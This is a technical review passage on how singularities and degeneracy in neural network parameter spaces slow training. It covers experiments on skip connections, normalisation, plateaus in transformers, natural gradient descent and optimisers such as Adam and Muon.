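Orhan and Pitkow ran the main early test in deep networks. They proposed that skip connections, which make very deep networks much easier to train, help partly by removing singularities. Skip connections give each unit the signal of its counterpart in the layer below, so a unit with zero weights still carries a signal and two units with equal weights still differ.

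Orhan and Pitkow trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, each with 20 layers of 128 ReLU units and 709,652 parameters. The plain network had no skip connections, the residual network had them between neighbouring layers, and in the "hyper-residual" network each layer received them from every earlier hidden layer. The hyper-residual network learned fastest and the plain one slowest.

They measured degeneracy by estimating the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that lie near zero. The Hessian has 709,652 rows, too many to diagonalise, so they multiplied it repeatedly by random vectors to estimate the averages of the first four powers of the eigenvalues. They then fitted a distribution with a narrow peak at zero and a skewed tail to those averages. The plain network had the largest share of near-zero eigenvalues and the hyper-residual network the smallest. The gap was widest early in training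 and seemed to reverse later. In networks with 14,292 parameters, where they could compute every eigenvalue, the estimates were slightly too low but rose and fell with the true values.

Two things weaken the link between this measurement and overlap and elimination. The fit allowed at most 0.1% of the eigenvalues, about 710, to lie in the tail, so the comparison between architectures rests on a tiny part of the spectrum. Near-zero eigenvalues can also come from symmetries that hold everywhere in parameter space, such as rescaling a ReLU unit's weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) distinguishes these symmetries from degeneracies that arise only in particular regions. Rescaling gives the plain network one flat direction for each of its 2,560 hidden units, whether or not the network trains well. Skip connections also break this symmetry, so they could reduce the number of near-zero eigenvalues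 without keeping any units from merging or dying.

### The best and worst of 100 runs

Orhan and Pitkow next compared networks with the same architecture. They trained 100 plain networks with 30 hidden layers, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and ranked them by average training accuracy over 100 passes through the data. Compared with the best ten, the worst ten had

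- more near-zero Hessian eigenvalues,
- smaller input weights, which put them closer to elimination,
- more strongly correlated input weights, which put them closer to overlap, and
- more linear dependence between the units in a layer.

The pattern also appeared on two other image datasets, and in a comparison of the best and worst 40 of 400 smaller networks.

All 100 networks started with similarly small gradients, so a difference in vanishing gradients is not an obvious explanation. Vanishing gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. If each layer passes back 80% of the signal, the first of 30 layers receives about 0.1% of it.

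The comparison is still a correlation, and poor scaling could cause both the overlap and the slow training. In a badly scaled deep network, the signals in a layer can be nearly the same for every input. Every unit in the next layer then receives updates along nearly the same direction, so the units' input weights become more alike.

### Changing the network to remove singularities

In the first of three interventions, Orhan and Pitkow left out skip connections and broke the symmetry between units in another way. They drew a random target for each unit's bias, the constant term in its input, and penalised each bias for differing from its target. Different targets keep the units distinguishable, and positive ones keep them active. In 30-layer networks this penalty improved training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though not as much as skip connections did. An ordinary penalty that pulled all biases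 towards zero did not help. Early in training, the gradients with random targets were almost identical to those of the plain network, so the improvement did not come from fixing vanishing gradients.

The settings that worked best, however, are evidence against symmetry as the whole explanation. For CIFAR-10 the targets had a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so they differed widely between units. For CIFAR-100 the mean was 0.91 and the standard deviation only 0.03, so every unit had almost the same target. The improvement on CIFAR-100 must therefore come mainly from the positive biases. These prevent dead units, as Orhan and Pitkow intended, but they also make a ReLU network closer to linear, because each unit is active for more inputs. Greater linearity could help on its own, and Orhan and Pitkow mention a similar rival explanation for why skip connections help.

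Orhan and Pitkow's strongest evidence comes from changing the matrix used in the skip connections. A random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and gives every unit a different mixture of the previous layer, worked slightly better than the identity matrix. Replacing more of the matrix's columns with copies of others made training progressively worse. Copies also make gradients vanish, so they built a second family of matrices with correlated columns but eigenvalues of size 1. Gradients did not vanish with these matrices and were often larger than with orthogonal ones, but training was still slower when the columns were more correlated.

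This rules out vanishing gradients as the sole cause, but not poor scaling. A matrix whose eigenvalues all have size 1 can still stretch some signals and shrink others. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 10\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but it makes the vector $(0,1)$ about ten times longer. Correlated columns make such distortions likely, and repeated layers can compound them.

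### The hostile initialisation

Orhan and Pitkow also tested whether skip connections help only by giving the network a better starting point. They subtracted the identity matrix from a residual network's starting weights, so that the weights initially cancelled the skip connections. Training became only slightly worse. They concluded that skip connections help mainly by changing the loss surface itself.

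In a linear network the subtraction would cancel the skip connection exactly, and their analysis shows that skip connections there only move the singularities away from typical starting weights. In their nonlinear network the cancellation fails. If $W_0$ is the original weight matrix and $x$ the layer's input, the altered layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W_0x - x) + x = \max(W_0x,\ x),$$

taken unit by unit. The output is never smaller than the input, so the signal still gets through. Orhan and Pitkow themselves found that the gradients of these networks did not shrink quickly at the start. The hostile start was therefore not very hostile, and the result says little about how well a residual network would train from a start that really reproduced the plain one.

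They also trained networks with only two hidden layers of 16 units, where gradients have little chance to vanish. Residual networks had less overlap and fewer near-zero eigenvalues than plain ones, and gradient size closely tracked the amount of overlap during training. But the residual networks were only slightly more accurate, so the singularities did little harm, if any, in shallow networks of this kind.

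Orhan and Pitkow claim only that skip connections work partly because they remove singularities. The experiments support this claim, mostly through the matrices with correlated columns, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from removing singularities.

### Channels that switch off

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Normalization and Elimination Singularity in Neural Networks*, studied another way that units can die, which occurs in convolutional networks for images. Each filter in these networks produces a channel, a map of its responses across the image. A typical layer applies the filters, normalises the channels and passes them through the ReLU. If a channel's normalised values are always negative, the ReLU outputs zero for every image and its gradient is also zero, so the channel rarely recovers.

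The type of normalisation affects how likely this is. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each channel to have mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of images, so every channel has some positive values in each batch. Layer and group normalisation rescale many channels together, one image at a time, so a channel whose values are much lower than those of the others can stay negative. If a channel's values are normally distributed with variance 1, it is active about 16% of the time when its mean is −1 and about 0.1% of the time when its mean is −3.

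Qiao and colleagues measured the differences between channel means in ResNet-110, a 110-layer residual network, during training on CIFAR-10. The differences were larger with layer normalisation than with group normalisation, which fits the usual finding that group normalisation works better on images. They almost disappeared when the researchers also standardised each filter's weights to have mean 0 and a fixed variance. This evidence shows only a correlation between larger differences and worse performance.

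Qiao and colleagues also changed the channels' statistics directly. In a four-layer network, they gave each channel a preset mean and standard deviation, drawn at random and fixed during training. Accuracy fell as the means moved away from 0 and the standard deviations away from 1, and some networks failed to train, although they had trainable parameters that could have undone the presets. The change in statistics therefore caused the damage. But Qiao and colleagues define closeness to a singularity as distance from batch normalisation, and they did not test whether dead channels caused the harm. A channel with a large preset standard deviation also outweighs the others in the next layer, which is a scaling problem even if every channel is active. And since they reported accuracy, the experiment does not measure any delay in training.

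Their longer paper, *Micro-Batch Training with Batch-Channel Normalization and Weight Standardization* (2019), explains why they did not use the usual definition of elimination, in which a unit's output weights are zero. In a trained ResNet-50, the smallest channel output weights in each layer were still about 55% of the layer's average, so no channel was near elimination in that sense.

In the networks that Guo and colleagues simulated, each unit had a single output weight, which has to pass through zero to change sign. A channel in a large network has many output weights, and all of them would have to reach zero together. The high rate of elimination in small single-output networks may therefore not carry over to large ones. The ResNet-50 figure was measured after training, so the network could still have passed briefly near singularities during training.

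### Degeneracy in transformers

To attribute a plateau to a singularity, researchers would have to show that the parameters are close to a particular singular set during the plateau, and that moving them away from it shortens the plateau. Recent work on transformers has shown parts of this.

*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities in Neural Network Optimizations* (2026) uses "singularity" in a different sense, for weight matrices with a low stable rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a matrix with singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.02. A low stable rank does not by itself make the Fisher matrix lose rank, and the paper connects it with unstable training rather than with plateaus.

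The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ is more relevant to singularities than the Hessian. It measures how much low-loss volume surrounds a point, and it is lower at more singular points. A direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to $\lambda$, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing. The Hessian can't distinguish the quartic direction from the flat one because the second derivative is zero along both.

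Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated $\lambda$ repeatedly during training with

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - L(\theta^*)\right).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the network's current parameter setting, $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The average is over settings that Langevin dynamics samples near $\theta^*$. If many nearby settings have almost as low a loss as $\theta^*$, the average loss stays low and so does $\hat\lambda$.

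They studied a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They split training into stages at the points where $\hat\lambda$ levelled off. In the language model, these points came at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps, and most stages matched a change in what the model could do.

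| Steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens, using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text |

These stage boundaries are pauses in $\hat\lambda$, not in the loss, so they do not mark plateaus in the sense used in the theory of singular points. The stages would support the singularity account if $\hat\lambda$ were low during a plateau in the loss and rose as the plateau ended, but Hoogland and colleagues did not test for that pattern. In the language model, $\hat\lambda$ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In the regression model, it fell for much of late training, as many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues note that no current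 theory of training accounts for these falls, and saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts that complexity grows.

The estimator is also least reliable near a saddle, because theory defines $\lambda$ only at a local minimum. At a saddle, some nearby settings have a lower loss than $\theta^*$, so $\hat\lambda$ reflects both degeneracy and how much the loss can still fall. This matters because many of the plateaus should be at saddles, though Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates by keeping the sampling close to $\theta^*$. Despite the word "drives" in their title, they leave a causal link to future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, adds that researchers have so far matched changes in $\lambda$ to known events after training was over, and have not predicted a transition in advance.

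### Plateaus in transformers

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied plateaus directly by training small transformers on simple algorithmic tasks. In the main task, the model is given 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used new data, so memorisation played no part.

Within about 50 steps, the model began to repeat the same token, and its hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The loss then barely fell until about step 150, while the attention layer gradually learned which inputs each output depends on.

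They then multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by 10 from the start of training. The hidden states never became so alike, with a peak similarity of about 0.6, and training was faster. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. Starting the model with its final attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting it with the final weights of its other components did not.

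These experiments show that slow learning of attention causes much of the plateau, but they do not link it to a singularity. Parallel hidden states mean that the model treats different positions alike, which is different from an overlap singularity, where different hidden units have the same weights. Gopalani and Hu did not measure the Fisher matrix or determine why attention is slow to learn. Their attention layer had no softmax function, which rules out one known source of vanishing gradients.

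Large language models go through a similar state very early in training. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the average similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Whatever causes this state, it occupies a small part of a long training run.

Theory gives a clearer link to saddles in simplified transformers. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) derives a formula for the whole loss curve of a transformer without nonlinearities, and the formula closely matches simulations. As in deep linear networks, plateaus occur when the model has learned some patterns in the data but the parameters for slower ones are still near their starting values, in some cases close to a saddle at zero. The loss curve of a nonlinear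 transformer trained on modular arithmetic was only qualitatively similar.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) provides the closest match in a nonlinear transformer. The task is to predict the next token in sequences where each token depends on the three before it. A model could use a simpler strategy and predict from only the last two tokens, the last one or none. The paper shows that the loss has near-stationary points that correspond to these simpler strategies. During training, the test loss plateaued at the losses of these strategies, starting with uniform guessing, and the changes inside the model between plateaus agreed with the theory.

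This is what saddle-to-saddle dynamics would look like in a transformer, and the stationary points offer a reason for the slow progress. But a near-zero gradient does not show that the Fisher matrix loses rank. A matching loss also does not prove that training passed close to the points in the theory, because many parameter settings implement the same simple strategy and only some of them are near-stationary.

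## Can a different training method avoid the slowdown?

Gradient descent slows near a singularity because its steps shrink as it gets closer, so a method that lengthens the steps should help. Natural gradient descent does this, and in simulations of small models it removes the plateaus. But no one can compute it exactly for a large network, and methods that need less computation keep only part of the effect. All of these methods change only the update. Orhan and Pitkow tested skip connections, which change the network, and bias penalties, which change the loss.

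### Dividing by the Fisher matrix

Amari proposed natural gradient descent in 1998. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla L(\theta).$$

Ordinary gradient descent penalises large moves in the parameters, whereas the natural gradient penalises large changes in the model's output distribution. The natural gradient therefore takes long steps in directions where the parameters barely affect the output.

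A model with one parameter $q$ and output $q^2$ shows the effect. Its singular point is $q = 0$, where the output stops responding to small changes in $q$, as it does when two hidden units merge. If the target is $s$, the loss is $\tfrac12(q^2 - s)^2$ and the Fisher matrix is the single number $4q^2$. The two flows are

$$\text{ordinary: } \dot q = 2q(s - q^2), \qquad \text{natural: } \dot q = \frac{s - q^2}{2q}.$$

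Under the natural gradient, the output $f = q^2$ obeys $\dot f = s - f$, as if there were no singularity. When $s$ is positive and $q$ is near $0$, ordinary gradient flow moves away from $q = 0$ at a speed proportional to $q$, while natural gradient flow moves away at a speed proportional to $1/q$. When $s = 0$, the redundant case, ordinary gradient flow shrinks $q$ as $t^{-1/2}$, while natural gradient flow shrinks it exponentially.

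In their 2006 survey, Amari and colleagues work this out for the Gaussian whose mean lies on a double cone, with distance $\xi$ and angle $\theta$ as before. They put the target at $\xi = 1$ and $\theta = 0$. Ordinary gradient flow turns the angle at the rate $\dot\theta = -\xi\sin\theta$. Multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix gives the natural gradient flow

$$\dot\xi = \tfrac12(1+\cos\theta) - \xi, \qquad \dot\theta = -\frac{\sin\theta}{\xi}.$$

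Natural gradient flow changes the angular speed from order $\xi$ to order $1/\xi$. At $\theta = 150°$ and $\xi = 0.1$, the speed is 0.05 under ordinary gradient flow and 5 under natural gradient flow. Starting from $\xi = 1.5$ and $\theta = 150°$, the loss curve had a clear plateau under ordinary gradient descent and no plateau under natural gradient descent. A network with one hidden unit showed the same difference.

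That start is on the same half of the cone as the target. From the other half, where $\xi$ is negative, the angle turns quickly towards 180°, $\xi$ approaches zero exponentially, and natural gradient flow ends at the apex with a loss of 1, although the target has a loss of 0. This happens because the natural gradient takes the steepest route over the surface of the cone, and the apex is the point on the wrong half nearest the target. Unless $\theta$ is exactly 180°, ordinary gradient flow crosses the apex and then moves slowly beside it. With finite steps, the natural gradient may also cross by numerical accident, because the angle starts to overshoot once $|\xi|$ is below half the learning rate.

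### Overlapping components and merging units

In a two-component mixture, ordinary gradient descent is slow because it has to match the third moment of the data, $V_3$, as well as the excess variance $V$. To leading order the Fisher matrix is diagonal in these two quantities, with entries ½ and ⅙, and natural gradient flow is

$$\dot V = V^* - V, \qquad \dot V_3 = V_3^* - V_3.$$

Under natural gradient flow, both errors shrink at rate 1 regardless of the separation, while under ordinary gradient flow the slower error takes longer to shrink as the true components get closer. When the components nearly coincide, the parameters have to move fast to change $V$ and $V_3$ at a fixed rate. Amari and colleagues find terms of order $u^{-2}$ in the update of $u$ and $u^{-3}$ in the update of $\pi$. In their simulation, the natural gradient did not get stuck on the curve of equal variance.

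Natural gradient flow is also much faster when the data come from a single component. Starting from equal weights and a separation of 0.1, ordinary gradient flow takes about 7,200 units of time to reduce $V$ tenfold, and natural gradient flow takes 2.3. But the loss starts at just 0.0000016, so the difference matters only to someone who needs accurate means.

Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari (2008), in *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, solved the redundant case for two hidden units. The inverse Fisher matrix diverges there, so they used a "blow-down", a change of coordinates that collapses parameter settings that produce the same function to one point. They found that the natural gradient converges directly and quickly to the true function, while ordinary gradient descent approaches it slowly and indirectly. Their simulations agreed well with the formulas.

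The 2018 review by Amari and colleagues extends this result, which covered one input, to any number of inputs. In the present notation its coordinates are

$$\tau = (1-z^2)|u|^2, \qquad \sigma = z(1-z^2)|u|^3,$$

and in the redundant case both decay as $e^{-t}$. Their ratio, $z|u|$, therefore stays constant. Unless $z$ starts at zero, the two units do not merge. Instead $|z|$ rises to 1, so one output weight goes to zero while the units' input weights stay apart. The natural gradient reaches the right function by switching off the spare unit, whereas ordinary gradient descent slowly makes the two units alike.

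When the best solution needs both units, the review shows that $\tau$ and $\sigma$ change at a finite speed even at the overlap, and concludes that the trajectory passes straight through the singularity. This is less certain than the result for the redundant case, because the regions with $|z| < 1$ and $|z| > 1$ meet at only one point in these coordinates, and a typical trajectory would miss it. As a trajectory approaches $\tau = 0$ elsewhere, the separation grows, since $|u|$ is at least $|\sigma/\tau|$ when $|z| < 1$, and the trajectory soon leaves the region where the small-$u$ expansion holds. The pair doesn't stall, but the analysis does not determine where it goes.

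For networks with all output weights fixed at 1, there is a more complete calculation. Inoue and colleagues followed two student units learning from two teacher units at an angle $\kappa$. Near the saddle the angle $\lambda$ between the student units obeys

$$\dot\lambda = \frac{2}{\lambda}\tan^2\frac{\kappa}{2}.$$

Integrating this from a small angle gives $\lambda \approx \kappa\sqrt t$ for small $\kappa$, so the student's angle reaches the teacher's after about one unit of time, however similar the teacher's units are. Under ordinary gradient flow, each growth by a factor of $e$ takes 540 units of time at 10°. The formula holds only near the saddle, but the full equations and simulations with 1,000 inputs both showed almost no plateau at low learning rates. *Slow dynamics due to singularities of hierarchical learning machines* describes a second slow stretch, near an optimum close to a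 singularity. This stretch also disappears.

The natural gradient seems less necessary in networks with several outputs, however. According to the 2018 review, these networks have no attracting segment to escape, and the power-law slowdown disappears even in the redundant case. The review still recommends the natural gradient for the plateaus that remain.

### What the inverse costs

At a singular point the Fisher matrix has no inverse. Information geometry, the theory behind the natural gradient, needs that inverse, so it does not cover the singular set itself, as *Dead Directions* points out. The results above describe what happens near that set, where the inverse exists but is very large.

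When the inverse Fisher matrix is very large, finite steps can overshoot. In the one-parameter model with $s = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, one natural gradient step from $q = 0.001$ lands at about $q = 5$, where the output is 25 instead of 1. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that the natural gradient in theory follows the same path through the space of models whatever parameters describe them, but that finite steps break this invariance and only more elaborate step rules reduce the error. Rattray and Saad (1999), in *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and natural gradient descent, each at its best learning rate, and natural gradient descent performed better in every case. But for $K$ hidden units its best rate scales as $K^{-2}$ during the symmetric phase and as $K^{-1}$ later if there is no noise, and they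 considered the early rate hard to set in practice.

Multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix also amplifies gradient noise. Near the true parameters, the natural gradient from a single example has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\lambda$ along a direction where the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue $\lambda$. For mixture components 0.25 apart, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.00001, which gives a standard deviation of about 316. Averaging a million examples reduces it to 0.3, which is still larger than the separation, so the learning rate has to be small enough to average out the noise over many steps. Amari and colleagues used a million new samples per step in their mixture simulation, which few real problems would allow.

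The usual safeguard is damping, which replaces $F$ with $F + \epsilon I$ for a small positive $\epsilon$. In the one-parameter model the flow becomes

$$\dot q = \frac{2q(s-q^2)}{4q^2 + \epsilon}.$$

When $q$ is well below $\sqrt\epsilon/2$, the damped flow is ordinary gradient flow sped up by a factor of $1/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, escape is a hundred times faster than without the Fisher matrix, but the speed is still proportional to $q$, and the redundant case still converges as a power law. Damping therefore removes the repulsion from the singular point and leaves only a constant-factor speed-up.

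The other obstacle is storing the Fisher matrix, which has $10^{12}$ entries for one layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand units. Computing it exactly also requires the distribution of the inputs. Adaptive natural gradient descent avoids the inversion by correcting a running estimate of $F^{-1}$ with each example, so the computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters instead of the cube. It has two learning rates, $\eta$ for the weights and $\rho$ for the estimate. *Dynamics of the Adaptive Natural Gradient Descent Method for Soft Committee Machines* (Inoue, Park and Okada, 2004) found that a simplified version performs about as well as the exact method when $\eta/\rho$ is small. When $\eta/\rho$ is large, the plateau returns, probably because the estimate changes too slowly to track the weights. The weights diverge when $\rho$ exceeds roughly 0.05.

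An approximation that takes less computation keeps one block of the Fisher matrix for each unit and sets everything else to zero, which leaves $10^9$ entries for the example layer. In the 2018 review, Amari and colleagues argue that this unit-wise natural gradient still helps near an overlap, because the block of the unit that receives the merging pair's signals contains the imbalance $z$. For a trapped pair with one output, the gradient in $z$ and the matching Fisher entry are both of order $|u|^2$. Dividing the gradient by the Fisher entry cancels this factor, so $z$ moves towards an exit at a speed that does not depend on how similar the units have become. Damping removes this benefit once $|u|^2$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$.

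### The objection from negative curvature

For a squared loss, natural gradient descent is a form of the Gauss–Newton method, a standard way of fitting nonlinear models. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output, with one row per example, the Hessian is

$$\nabla^2L = J^{\mathsf T}J + S,$$

where $S$ adds up each example's error times the second derivatives of the output. Gauss–Newton keeps $J^{\mathsf T}J$, which corresponds to the Fisher matrix, and drops $S$. Mizutani and Dreyfus (2010), in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*, object that $J^{\mathsf T}J$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the natural gradient cannot exploit negative curvature, the directions in which the loss bends downwards. They propose following those directions to leave plateaus.

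Their theorems show that negative curvature is common around overlapping units. One of their examples uses logistic units to fit four points with targets 0, 1, 0 and 1. The best single unit has an output weight of about 1.02. Splitting that weight equally between two copies gives a Hessian with no negative eigenvalue, but splitting it as −1.53 and 2.55 gives an eigenvalue of −0.23. These splits are $z = 0$ and $z = 4$ in the present notation, so they lie on the attracting and repelling parts, respectively, of the critical line that Fukumizu and Amari described.

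On the attracting part itself, then, there is no negative curvature to follow. Just beside it, though, the proposal is more useful than this suggests. If both units have equal output weights and their shared input weights are slightly off the best value, the Hessian in the two differences, of output weights and of constant terms, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & e\\ e & d\end{pmatrix},$$

where $e$ is small and $d$ is positive. One eigenvalue is about $-e^2/d$, and its direction is almost entirely a change in the split of the output weights. Following it would move the pair along the critical line towards an exit, which ordinary gradient descent hardly does. The curvature is tiny, however. With $e = 0.01$ and $d = 1$ it is −0.0001, and an algorithm would have to tell that apart from zero.

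A positive matrix can help a trajectory leave a saddle. In the one-parameter model, the loss has negative curvature near $q = 0$ when $s$ is positive. The natural gradient does not use this curvature, but it still escapes because the downhill direction beside the saddle already points outwards and the gradient is merely small. The Fisher matrix shrinks as $q^2$ and the gradient as $q$, so dividing the gradient by the Fisher matrix gives a large step away from the saddle.

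A general answer to Mizutani and Dreyfus would require showing that the Fisher matrix loses rank in the same directions in which the Hessian is negative, and that the benefit remains under damping. At a saddle where the Fisher matrix keeps full rank, the natural gradient escapes only exponentially, like ordinary gradient descent. Mizutani and Dreyfus also cite Michael Powell's older proof that Gauss–Newton can converge to a point where $J$ loses rank although the gradient isn't zero. The failure in the wrong half of the cone is related.

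Their own examples don't settle the matter either, because none of them uses natural gradient descent. In the XOR problem, where a network must output 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is on, there are four examples and nine weights. $J^{\mathsf T}J$ therefore has rank at most four everywhere, so the natural gradient needs damping or a substitute for the inverse from the start. For a classification problem with three points, they give a direction that is perpendicular to the gradient and lowers the loss all the way to the solution. This shows that the gradient can miss a way out, but they built the direction by subtracting the starting weights from a known solution. For problems of up to medium size, they suggest existing trust-region methods, which limit each step to a region where a quadratic approximation is reliable. For larger problems, they warn that a common approximation picks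 an arbitrary direction of negative curvature and can slow learning.

### Long steps along a ravine

Wang and colleagues avoid matrices altogether in their method for fitting mixtures with more components than the true distribution has. The flat directions at the solution, along which the loss rises only as the fourth power of distance, are tangent to a surface they call a ravine. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the ravine quickly and then moves slowly along it.

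Their remedy is the Polyak step, which sets the step size from the remaining loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{L(\theta) - L_{\min}}{|\nabla L(\theta)|^2}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

For the loss $x^2 + y^4$, the ravine is the line $x = 0$. On the ravine, a Polyak step shrinks $y$ to exactly $\tfrac34$ of its value, however small $y$ is. A gradient descent step with fixed step size $\eta$ shrinks $y$ by only a fraction $4\eta y^2$, which is 0.4% at $\eta = 0.1$ and $y = 0.1$.

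The Polyak step size at $y = 0.1$ is 6.25, far above the limit of 1 at which gradient steps in $x$ become unstable, so a step of this size magnifies any small error in $x$ more than elevenfold. The method therefore follows each long step with several short gradient steps, which bring $x$ back towards zero before the next long one. In the mixture, a long step is safe only if the distance from the ravine is at most on the order of the cube of the spread within the clusters of fitted components.

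If each of $I$ long steps comes with $K$ short ones, the loss falls exponentially in the smaller of $I$ and $K$. Reaching a loss of $\epsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $\log^2(1/\epsilon)$ gradient evaluations, compared with $\epsilon^{-1/2}$ for gradient EM. Ignoring constants, that is about 190 evaluations instead of 1,000 for a loss of $10^{-6}$, and 760 instead of a million for $10^{-12}$. The gain is modest unless the user wants a very accurate fit.

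The theorem needs several conditions:

- The true components have the same known covariance and are far apart, as in the convergence theorem of Zhou, Xu and colleagues.
- An earlier phase has already brought every fitted component that keeps any weight close to a true mean.
- The total weight of each cluster of fitted components matches the true component's weight. If the largest relative mismatch is $\Delta$, the guarantee stops at a loss of order $\Delta^2$.
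- The algorithm has access to the exact loss and its gradient, with no sampling error.

The method also requires the value of $L_{\min}$. In the paper this is zero, because the loss is the divergence from a known true distribution. With real data, nobody knows the best achievable log-likelihood, and a wrong guess makes the long steps too long or too short once the remaining loss is comparable to the error in the guess.

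Wang and colleagues tested the method by fitting 20 components to a three-component mixture in five dimensions, using 10 million samples to approximate the exact loss. They took one Polyak step for every 20 gradient EM steps. Gradient EM had trouble reducing the spread inside each cluster, while the Polyak steps cut it sharply and only slightly disturbed the cluster means. The method kept its advantage when they started the means at random and learned the weights until the loss reached 0.001, then froze the weights. They also tested fixed weight mismatches from 0.0001 to 0.1. Small mismatches barely changed the speed, but large ones made the loss stall at a higher value.

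They also tested whether gradient EM might remove the spare components itself, which would make their method unnecessary. After 50 iterations, more than three components usually still had a weight above 0.01, especially in low dimensions. All the data were synthetic, and gradient EM was the only other method they tested, so the comparison shows that the slowdown is avoidable in principle but not that their method is the best way to avoid it.

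### Adam, Muon and large steps

Most practitioners train neural networks with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients, so a small but consistent gradient still produces a full-sized step. Adam should therefore move away from a singularity at constant speed. If noise dominates the gradient, the divisor mostly reflects the noise, and the average step is again proportional to the distance from the singularity.

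Adam does not help separate a merged pair of units, and may make them harder to separate. As under SGD, the difference between their output weights stays fixed while the units overlap. SGD can still push the units apart, because the gradients of their input weights differ by the factor $v_i$. Adam divides that factor out, so two units with output weights of the same sign receive almost identical steps. More generally, *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) shows that gradient descent and Adam both respect the symmetry between interchangeable units. For gradient descent, it concludes that training can reduce the loss stably only while the topology of the set of units is preserved, which for a finite set means that distinct units do not merge. Very large steps are therefore not a safe way to separate overlapping units.

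Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, replaces each gradient matrix with one that has the same singular directions but all singular values equal to 1. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) analyses approximating a matrix by a product of two others, which is a deep linear network of depth 2. Muon learns all the leading singular directions at the same rate, and the weakest finishes first, whereas gradient descent learns them one at a time, strongest first.

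If Muon makes every weight in a chain grow at speed 1, the product of two weights reaches half of a target $s$ at time $\sqrt{s/2}$. For strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, that is 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, practically independent of the starting scale. Gradient flow from weights of 0.001 takes 10 to 70 times as long, and starting from 0.000001 roughly doubles its times. The absolute times depend on the learning rates, but the order in which the patterns are learned and the effect of the starting scale do not. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that larger starting weights also shorten the plateaus of gradient descent, but there is less reason to use them with Muon. A drawback of Muon is that a run stopped early does not contain the strongest patterns in nearly finished form, as a gradient descent run would.

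Rhee and colleagues also found that Muon does not diverge when the learning rate exceeds the limit set by the sharpest direction of the loss. Gradient descent must stay below that limit, so it moves slowly along flat directions. Muon can instead start with a high rate and converge rapidly as the rate decays exponentially. The rate has to fall because steps of fixed size overshoot the solution by about their own length.

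*Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on simulated saddles with 256 to 8,192 dimensions and negative curvature between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-2}$. Muon did not need more steps to escape as the dimension grew, and under some conditions it needed fewer. These saddles have a definite downward direction, like those that Amari and colleagues blame for the plateaus in networks with several outputs. They are a poor model of the attracting part of a critical line, which has no downward direction.
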